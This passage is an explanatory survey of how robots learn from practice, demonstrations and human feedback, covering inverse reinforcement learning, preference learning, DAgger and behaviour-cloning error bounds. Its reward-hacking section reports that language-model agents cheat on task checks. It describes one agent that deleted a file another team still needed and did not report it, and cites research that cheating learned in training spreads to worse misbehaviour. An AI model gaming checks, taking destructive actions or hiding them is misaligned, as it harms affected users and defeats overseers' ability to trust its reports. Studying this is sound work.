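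They then had the robot hang an oven mitt on a hook, where the colours in the camera image were enough to detect success. The success rate of an unchanged policy fell significantly over several hundred attempts in one day, then recovered after the mitt had lain still for several hours. The researchers suspect that constant handling had bent the mitt out of shape. The mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it so that the robot could pull it back.

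If one reset in 100 fails, a robot due to make 600 attempts overnight would get through them all without help on about one night in 400.

Mirchandani and colleagues switched to rigid objects for their main comparison. They used two real tasks (hanging a roll of tape on a hook and fitting a nut onto a peg) and five simulated ones. Adding the robot's own successes to the training data improved performance by 10% to 20% on average, and the benefit usually levelled off as attempts accumulated. On three of the simulated tasks, adding these successes sometimes made performance slightly worse. A small number of extra human demonstrations helped more, even when compared with ten times as many autonomous attempts.

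A robot's successes come mostly from situations it can already handle. If it succeeds only when the tape lies to the left of the hook, its next hundred successful examples will all have the tape on the left.

These results are strong evidence against the hope that robots can teach themselves with little human effort. They are weaker evidence against reinforcement learning, because most of the experiments copied whole successful attempts, fumbles included, and discarded the failures. The researchers also tried methods that learn from failures, but these helped less than more demonstrations did. However, they trained every policy from scratch on a single task, and they acknowledge that pretraining or training on several tasks together might change the outcome. π*0.6 had both pretraining and estimates of how good each action was. But people also marked its episodes and corrected its mistakes,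 so it does not show that robots can learn from practice with little human effort.

Advocates of reinforcement learning can hope that resetting tasks and detecting success will become easier. A robot that learns both to fold and to unfold can use each task as the reset for the other, and large pretrained models may become good general-purpose success detectors. Mirchandani and colleagues mention both possibilities. A simulator makes resets trivial and success easy to measure, but what the robot learns there must still work on a real sock.

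### Earning the score without doing the job

When a success detector has an error rate of 15%, failures can make up more than 15% of the attempts it rewards. Suppose a robot tries to fold a sock 1,000 times and succeeds 300 times. The detector rewards 85% of the good folds, which is 255, and 15% of the 700 bad ones, which is 105. Failures then make up 105 of the 360 rewarded attempts, or 29%.

Random errors of this kind would mostly slow the robot down, but detectors also make systematic ones. Mirchandani and colleagues describe a common failure in which the robot folded the sock twice, in a Z shape, which is hard to see without measuring depth. If, for example, a robot succeeds 60% of the time when it aims for a proper fold and 90% of the time when it aims for a Z, and the detector accepts both, then aiming for the Z earns an average of 0.9 points per attempt and aiming for the proper fold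 earns 0.6. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour the Z, and the recorded success rate will rise from 60% to 90% while the robot almost stops folding socks properly.

This is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Examples can also differ from what the designer wants. The parcel robot copied its operators' hesitation, but an engineer could have found that fault by watching the recordings. Reinforcement learning can instead arrive at a fault that no one has seen before, because it searches for whatever earns the most reward.

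Such behaviour can be common in software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

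*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. A warehouse robot rewarded for clear floor space could do much the same with a pallet that someone still needed.

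The rates are uncertain. For example, the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences near the top of the list mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan tested finished models from different developers, so its tracker cannot show whether reinforcement learning made one model cheat or what kept another honest, but it does show that a capable agent need not cheat often.

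Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 focuses more on causes. According to Faisal, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A loophole in one task's reward might therefore affect behaviour beyond that task, though this finding too concerns software agents, not robots.

Silver and Sutton reply that a reward does not have to stay fixed. They propose training on two levels. At the lower level, the agent pursues a reward that combines measurements from the world, such as heart rate and hours of sleep for a user who wants to get fitter. At the upper level, the user's satisfaction adjusts how the reward combines them. A little human feedback could then direct a great deal of autonomous practice. If a machine built to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it consumed the Earth's resources. Silver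 and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set each other when someone exploits a loophole, and admit that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

For the sock robot, the reply works well. Anyone who opens the drawer will see the Z-folds, and an engineer can add a depth camera and resume training. The reply works less well where the first failure is serious or nobody checks the result. If a robot earns its reward for tightening a bolt by cross-threading it, nobody may correct the robot until the bolt comes loose on a motorway. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents which pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

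Inspection may also miss the cheating. Efroni notes that detection usually relies on people or language models as judges, and that both can be unreliable. He planted loopholes in his benchmark's tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A robot engineer could do the same by leaving the sock detector unable to recognise Z-folds and counting them with a separate depth camera. The count would show whether the robot exploits a loophole when it finds one, but the engineer would still have to discover the loopholes that nobody planted.

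## The case for inferring the goal behind the examples

A sock-folding robot can earn its reward with Z-folds because its designer did not specify everything that makes a fold good. A robot that copies demonstrations has a different weakness, because the recordings show what the expert did but not why. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning want the robot to infer the expert's reward from the recordings, then choose actions to earn it, even in situations the expert never faced.

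Suppose a warehouse operator steers a trolley around a wet patch. A behaviour-cloned policy may learn to swerve at that point in the aisle. A robot that inferred a penalty for wet floors would drive straight on once the patch had dried, and would avoid a spill in another aisle. Gammelli and colleagues point out that autonomous robots inevitably meet situations and combinations of tasks that nobody can list in advance. Supporters of inferring goals expect a goal to carry over to these new situations better than recorded actions.

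### Which rewards explain a behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), starts with the expert's policy and looks for rewards that would make it the best one. Let V(s′) be the total reward to expect from situation s′ onwards if the expert's policy continues, with later rewards counting for less. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives the condition that a reward must meet. In every situation s, the expert's action a₁ must lead on average to situations at least as valuable as those that any other action a leads to:

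Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

If the reward is zero everywhere, every V is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. The expert's policy is optimal under this reward, but so is every other policy, including one that drives the trolley into the shelves, which means the reward gives the robot no guidance.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences of their own. They favoured rewards under which the expert's behaviour does much better than the alternatives. They also added an adjustable penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes the reward towards zero in all but a few situations. These preferences are sensible, but they do not come from the demonstrations, and Ng and Russell accepted that others might work as well.

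The demonstrations may still fit several plausible rewards. If the wet patch lies in the only dark part of the aisle, the operator's detour fits a dislike of water or of the dark equally well. Demonstrations in other aisles could show which explanation is right. The expert still has to cover enough places to distinguish the possible goals, though these may be far fewer than the places where the robot will work.

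### Matching what the expert achieves

A robot may not need the right reward to do as well as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as which lane a car is in or whether it has just hit something. Abbeel and Ng remarked that they could drive but could not confidently write down the weights for driving well.

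Write μ(π) for the average amount of each feature that policy π produces over time, and w for the unknown weights. The expected reward of the policy is then w · μ(π), which means each average multiplied by its weight, all added up. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, then

|w · μ(robot) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ distance between μ(robot) and μ(expert)

This holds for every permitted set of weights, including the expert's, whatever they are, so a robot that nearly matches the expert's features must nearly match the expert's reward.

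Abbeel and Ng tested the idea in a motorway driving simulator. The table shows two features from their results for a careful driver, with lane use as a share of driving time. The last two columns give the scores under two invented sets of weights, assuming that only these two features matter.

| | Middle lane | Right lane | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Weights −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.203 | 0.598 | 0.480 | 0.198 |
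| Learned policy | 0.229 | 0.604 | 0.491 | 0.188 |

The distance between the two pairs of features is √(0.0254² + 0.0058²), or about 0.026. The scores differ by only about 0.01 under either set of weights, although the first driver likes the middle lane and the second dislikes it.

To find such a policy, the computer starts with a random one and looks for the weights under which the expert beats it by the most. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy for those weights, and repeats the process, each time looking for weights under which the expert beats every policy so far. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small advantage. The designer doesn't have to write a reward, but the reinforcement learning still needs a simulator or a lot of practice.

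Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of driving in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. For each style, the method produced a policy that drove in recognisably the same way, though a person picked it from the candidates after 30 rounds. The match was sometimes loose. In the style that aimed for other cars, the human driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%.

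In another test, on a grid of 16,384 cells, the method approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions. But the copying methods were weak. One moved at random in any cell the expert had not visited, and the other two used a single rule for each block of 256 cells. A modern network would generalise better. A four-legged robot described in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence. Its engineers used expert demonstrations to infer a reward for foot placement, which allowed the robot to plan its steps on different terrain.

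The proof covers only the features on the designer's list. If the list has no feature for cyclists, a policy can match the expert on every listed feature and still run cyclists over. The proof also assumes that the robot works in the same environment as the expert. In a new environment, the robot has to rely on the inferred weights, and Abbeel and Ng do not guarantee that those are correct. One of their drivers stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, so he hit some. The inferred weight for collisions was 0.0094, which means that the inferred goal slightly rewarded hitting cars.

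### Choosing between two clips

For some robots, nobody can give a useful demonstration. A person cannot show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but can recognise when it does one well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict rewards that fit the answers, while training the robot's policy to earn those predicted rewards.

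The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the rewards with the answers. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If two clips have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one three points ahead has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, with a pair of clips as the input and the person's choice as the label. Someone must still know which clip is better, but that is a much easier question to answer.

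With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the real reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each, were more mixed. The robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers, given in less than an hour. The researchers gave those answers themselves, so the backflip is weak evidence about how well untrained judges would do. But for most of the standard tasks, the answers came from contractors who knew nothing of the method.

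The judges had to keep answering as the robot improved. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the network learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the player sometimes avoided losing points but did not try to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips had not shown the kind of play the policy later discovered, so the network had no good basis for rating it.

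OpenAI used the same approach to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers to many of about 33,000. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers first trained the language model on the example answers with supervised learning. They then trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to score the language model's answers as it practised on about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels.

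The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. These figures measure the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons, so they do not show how much the comparisons added. Ouyang and colleagues say the method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

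Some recent work does without the separate reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes the chance that a person will prefer one attempt to another directly from the policy. If π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces attempt τ, and α is a positive number, then

P(person prefers τ₁) = π(τ₁)^α / (π(τ₁)^α + π(τ₂)^α)

When α is 1 and the policy is twice as likely to produce the first attempt as the second, the formula gives a probability of two thirds that the first is preferred. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with α × log π(τ) in place of the total reward. Training on comparisons therefore directly makes the policy more likely to produce the preferred attempts. This skips the step of learning a separate reward, but it leaves engineers without one to inspect or use to train a different robot.

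Physical Intelligence used success marks and quality scores, not comparisons, for its 2025 and 2026 robots. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored them. Asking which of two folded shirts looks better might therefore produce more reliable data than asking for a mark out of five, but people can recognise an obvious failure, such as a shirt on the floor, without a comparison.

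### Treating a written reward as evidence

A hand-written reward is also evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer's reward favours dirt over grass and ignores lava, because the training map has none. When the robot later works on a map with lava, it may drive straight in if it takes the reward literally.

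The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. Let w be the weights the designer has in mind, and φ the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map. The probability that the designer would write that reward is proportional to exp(β × w · φ), where a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w given the written reward. Because φ contains no lava, the written reward gives no reason to prefer one lava weight to another.

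Suppose the weight for lava could be −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely, and a short cut across one square of lava saves 3 points. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the short cut. A robot that plans for the worst of the three weights would lose 10 points to save 3, so it goes round. Uncertainty about the goal therefore protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously.

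Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot plan for the worst case, and it entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The task became much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

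The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. A household robot that refused to touch every new kind of packaging would be safe but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that robots should ask the designer in such cases. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, the method also requires a known set of rewards that the designer could have written and a prior probability for each possible true reward. If the designer's real goal is not among the possible true rewards, the method cannot infer it.

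*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also distinguishes the designer's true reward, which the agent does not know, from the supplied reward, which is an approximation because the true one is too complex to write down exactly. The agent in that model maximises the approximation, which is the step that inverse reward design changes.

### Teaching as a joint task

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the expert simply does the task while the robot watches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models the person and the robot as partners in a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

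In one example, the person makes two items of stationery, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot initially treats every paperclip value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumes the person is behaving as an expert, it can conclude from the two paperclips only that the value is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.80, which brings the total to 47.84.

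If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51. The person gives up 0.04 at the start but gains more than 3 overall. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, expert behaviour is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects expert behaviour.

Huang's team improved its parcel robot by copying its fastest operator, which suits behaviour cloning. A robot that infers goals might learn more from an operator who deliberately picked up a fragile parcel slowly and a sturdy one quickly. However, the best possible result requires the person and the robot to coordinate perfectly in advance, and it is hard to calculate even for small problems. An untrained operator's demonstrations are likely to mix teaching, efficient work and mistakes.

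### Telling goals from mistakes

All these methods need an assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Most assume that people choose the best action, or come close to it with random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without such an assumption, behaviour cannot reveal what a person wants.

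They describe a person as a reward combined with a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward could produce that behaviour when combined with some planner. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards. Watching the person in more places does not help here, although it did with the wet patch in the dark aisle, because both explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

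Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both takes only a short extra instruction, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the right one. An explanation in which the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way is among the simplest. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex, because it must specify every human bias and its strength.

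In their poker example, Alice calls Bob's bet with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection, have decided from his confidence that he holds those two cards, and be calling to let him win. Her goal could be to win the hand or to lose it, and she would make the same call.

Armstrong and Mindermann still see hope for inference. People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a small set of them into the robot. An engineer might specify, for instance, that warehouse staff do not damage parcels on purpose. Few people would dispute that assumption, but by specifying it the engineer has supplied part of the goal.

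Another reply is that a rough assumption about the demonstrator's behaviour may be good enough. *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* shows exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. Random slips do little harm if the method allows for them. Repeated mistakes of the same kind are more serious, because the method treats them as preferences.

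The robot could also ask people what they want, but their answers are behaviour too, so the theorem still applies. In principle, a person who always says the opposite of what they mean is as possible as an honest one. In practice, few engineers will doubt a warehouse supervisor who says that glass should not be broken. Assuming that people answer such questions sincerely is much safer than assuming that they never make mistakes at work.

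The result matters less if the robot only has to do as well as the expert in the same place. Abbeel and Ng's matching argument then works without separating goals from mistakes, though the robot copies some of both. A robot that has to outperform the expert or work somewhere new must distinguish behaviour that served the goal from behaviour that did not, such as an indecisive operator's pauses.

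## Whether the expert must also correct the learner's own mistakes

The recordings include an indecisive operator's pauses but not the robot's own mistakes, which it makes only after training. Those mistakes lead the robot into situations that the expert avoided. This kind of distribution shift gets worse as the expert gets better. Suppose a driver drifts half a metre from the middle of the lane once an hour. A five-minute recording then has about an 8% chance of showing how to steer back, and the chance would be lower with a more careful driver.

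Some researchers conclude that the expert must also label the situations the learner gets itself into. Others think recordings made in advance can be enough if engineers choose the right loss, type of policy or recordings.

### Recovery images for ALVINN

ALVINN, the network that steered a van in the late 1980s, had this problem when its training switched from computer-generated roads to a person's driving. Pomerleau points out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the person kept to the middle of the road, so the network, which sometimes strayed when it drove by itself, had never seen how to get back to the middle.

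Pomerleau therefore had the computer make 14 altered copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated by up to 6 degrees, so that the van appeared to be out of position. For each copy, the computer replaced the driver's steering direction with one that would bring the displaced van to the point on the road that the driver had been steering towards. If the driver had been steering towards a point 20 metres straight ahead, for example, a van displaced one metre to the right would have to aim about 3 degrees to the left.

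Training took about 50 rounds, each with one new camera image, so only 50 moments of human driving produced 750 examples. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a version that used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction in steps of 0.25 metres.

The method works because the correct recovery can be calculated with simple geometry. The driver knew where to go, and a formula could be used to calculate how to get there from positions the driver was never in. There is no comparable formula for how a robot should retrieve a sock that has slipped out of its gripper.

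Recovery images also don't help when the surroundings change for some other reason. Pomerleau trained one network on a dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side when driving the other way, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. More varied recordings would fix that, but the situations a learner will create through its own mistakes are harder to record in advance.

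### How one mistake leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total loss in performance from such mistakes can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of decisions in one attempt at a task (an episode).

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Let H be the horizon, and let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step while the robot is still on the expert's path. Assume the worst, which is that a robot that goes wrong once never finds its way back and gets every later action wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs H wrong actions, a first mistake at step 2 costs H − 1, and so on down to 1 at the last step. Multiplying each cost by ε and adding them up gives

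εH + ε(H − 1) + … + ε = εH(H + 1)/2

which is close to εH²/2 for a long task. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the sum is 50.5, so a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time could get half its actions wrong. The exact figure under these assumptions is 37, because the sum ignores the fact that a robot can get lost only once. A robot that returned to the expert's path straight after every slip would get only one action in 100 wrong.

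Ross and Bagnell's bound is εH², twice as large, because it allows for all the mistakes coming early. Over 100 steps, a policy that is always wrong at step 1, but would be right at every later step if it were still on the expert's path, has an average error of only 0.01 and yet fails at all 100 steps.

The effect of the square is easier to see when errors are rare. With ε = 0.0001, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 actions quadruples the expected number of wrong actions, from 0.5 to 2. At 50 motor commands a second, 200 actions take four seconds.

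### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which brings the expert back after the first round of training. It is a form of online imitation, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations the learner reaches. The steps are as follows:

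1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the newest policy control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for as many rounds as needed, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

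In step 2 the expert can also keep partial control, for example by choosing half the actions in the first such round and a quarter in the next. Early policies are poor, and without help the robot may spend most of an attempt in situations a better policy would never reach.

DAgger's guarantee depends on how easily the expert could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies costs no more than the expert does plus about

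uHε

and a small constant. If a wrong action never costs more than three steps, then u is 3, and with ε = 0.01 and H = 100 the extra cost is 3 instead of 37. If a mistake is beyond repair, u can be as large as H, and the bound is εH² again.

The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because its ε is the error rate on the situations that the learner's policies reached. These are more varied than the situations the expert reached, so getting 99% of them right may be harder.

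Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. Adding more laps of the person's own driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

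In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle, which never happened in the demonstrations. DAgger's early players got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those moments, and later players got free. On stages about 4,250 long, they covered an average distance of 3,030 when the expert shared control in the early rounds and 2,980 when it did not.

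The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where a program read words one letter at a time and used each guess to help read the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Unlike a wrong turn, which changes everything a driver sees, a misread letter changes only a small part of the program's next input.

For a physical robot, the hardest part is getting the labels. A planning program can label thousands of game positions, but no person can specify the right joint movements for each of the 3,000 situations in a one-minute attempt at 50 commands a second. Someone who turns a steering wheel while the learner drives also can't feel whether their corrections are working. And the robot must make its mistakes for real, perhaps while holding a full kettle, before anyone can label them.

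The expert's action may also be too difficult for the learner to copy. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) describes a variant of DAgger in which a coach substitutes an easier action that is nearly as good, then gradually raises the standard.

A common-sense compromise is for a person to watch the robot and take over when it gets into trouble, as people did when Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 practised. Each correction is a short demonstration that starts from the learner's mistake. The person labels the right actions by performing them, which is much easier than naming one 50 times a second, but someone still has to watch the robot.

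### Counting episodes instead of steps

The expert's corrections would be unnecessary if cloning could avoid the quadratic penalty. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions it can, using the logarithmic loss, −log π, with which engineers already train many robot policies.

If the robot and the expert start in the same place, they go through the same situations until they would first choose different actions. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so it can be estimated from the expert's recordings. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest total reward an episode can earn. A disagreement can reduce the total reward by at most R, whatever the robot does afterwards, so the expected loss is at most R times the chance of any disagreement.

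For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and the logarithm is natural. The horizon does not appear. With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations keep the loss to a tenth of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000. If each step can earn up to one point, R is equal to H, so the loss grows in proportion to the horizon and not to its square.

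This does not contradict the earlier derivation, which started from an error rate per step. A policy that gets 1% of its actions wrong over 100 steps might disagree with the expert in 63% of episodes if the errors occur independently, or in only 1% if they all fall in the same few episodes. Training with the logarithmic loss limits the relevant quantity, the chance of any disagreement during an episode.

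The result requires that Π contain the expert's policy and that the policy use the same parameters at every step. If a designer trains a separate policy for each step and allows a million candidates for each, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the quadratic penalty returns. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that, with separate policies, no method can avoid the penalty in the worst case, even one that queries the expert, because the learner can only guess in a situation that never came up in training. Foster and colleagues find that online imitation can still help with such policies when mistakes are recoverable.

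However, online imitation has no general advantage when the policy uses the same parameters at every step and can match the expert. Foster and colleagues construct a task in which each mistake sets the learner back by at most one step, and prove that no method can improve on the growth rate of their bound for cloning. If the expert varies its actions at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, but the same limit applies to online methods.

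In experiments, Foster and colleagues cloned experts that walked in a simulator or played an Atari game for different lengths of time. The clones did not lose a larger share of the reward on longer runs. Both experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning, so another network could presumably reproduce their behaviour.

The experts in the DAgger experiments were harder to imitate. In the kart game, the learner's policy was a weighted sum of the colours in a tiny image, which could hardly express everything a human driver does. In Mario, the expert used information that the learner lacked. This may be why extra demonstrations helped so little in those games.

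### Movements that never match exactly

Foster and colleagues' argument requires the robot to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is realistic when the robot picks from a short list, but not when it outputs a continuous value such as a steering angle, which will always be slightly wrong (7.01 degrees instead of 7, for example). The outcome then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. A deviation of a tenth of a millimetre soon disappears if each step multiplies it by 0.9, but grows to 1.4 metres after 100 steps if each step multiplies it by 1.1.

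A broom balanced upright is an unstable system, meaning that small deviations grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that when the system may be unstable, no method that learns from the expert's recordings alone can rule out errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

They also prove that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance fades by itself. This happens on some tasks if the imitator is smooth (meaning that its action changes gradually with the situation) and bases each action on the current situation, without randomness. Inferring the expert's reward does not help unless the robot can also practise.

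The proof involves two possible worlds that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each has its own expert, whose corrections keep the system stable in that world but would destabilise it in the other. A learner that copies the corrections may therefore apply them in the wrong world, where each one enlarges the error it was meant to remove. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not imitate either expert.

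Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a task. An ordinary cloned policy drifted steadily further off course. Taking random actions, or none, led to larger errors at first but smaller errors in the end than any of the learned policies. The simulation proves that cloning can be unreliable even with a stable robot and a competent expert. Because the researchers designed the task to be difficult, the result doesn't show how common the problem is on real robots.

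### Acting in chunks and disturbing the expert

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that robot builders already use. One is action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions before it receives new sensor readings. If the system is stable when left alone, a disturbance fades during the chunk, before the policy can react to it badly.

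Stability here means that if two robots start slightly apart and perform the same actions, the distance between them after t steps is at most C × ρᵗ times the starting distance, where C is at least 1 and ρ is less than 1. With C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the limit after one step is 1.8 times the starting distance, so a policy that reacts at every step may be reacting to an error that is still growing. The limit falls to 0.96 times the starting distance after 7 steps and 0.14 times after 25.

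Robot arms often meet this condition. In many systems the policy outputs target positions, and a separate fast controller moves the arm to them. If something nudges the gripper, this controller brings it back without help from the policy.

However, the controller can't bring back a cup that has slid across the table. Longer chunks also delay the robot's response to such events.

When the system is not stable by itself, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations is enough, provided that the expert can recover from small disturbances. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course and the recording includes the expert's correction, so the expert never has to see what the learner does. These examples serve the same purpose as ALVINN's shifted images, but the off-centre situations are real and the expert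 labels them.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with online methods on two simulated bodies. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, strong enough noise did as well as the online methods. On a humanoid, it was more reliable, partly because the learner's poor attempts led to situations that were not very useful to label. These results support the theory, but a person using a shaking joystick for an hour may demonstrate less well than a simulated expert.

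### An expert who slips

Human experts sometimes make mistakes, and the recording then contains a wrong label. Pomerleau expected this, so one version of ALVINN's training replaced five randomly chosen stored examples in every round, to remove those in which the driver had briefly steered the wrong way.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and otherwise slips, taking an action drawn from some distribution of errors. The learner's aim is to do as well as the expert would without the slips. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows in proportion to

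1 / (1 − η)^(H + 2)

even if the learner knows how often the expert slips and what the slips are like. With η = 0.05 and H = 50, cloning may need about 14 times as many demonstrations as it would from an expert who never slips. With H = 500, it may need about 150 billion times as many (1.5 × 10¹¹). Sriraman and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which is somewhat smaller but grows just as fast, so a cleverer way of learning from the same recordings would not solve the problem.

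If a task allows no recovery from a slip, only episodes without a slip so far can show what to do next. With a 5% chance of a slip at each step, one episode in 13 gets through 50 steps without one, but only one in 137 billion gets through 500.

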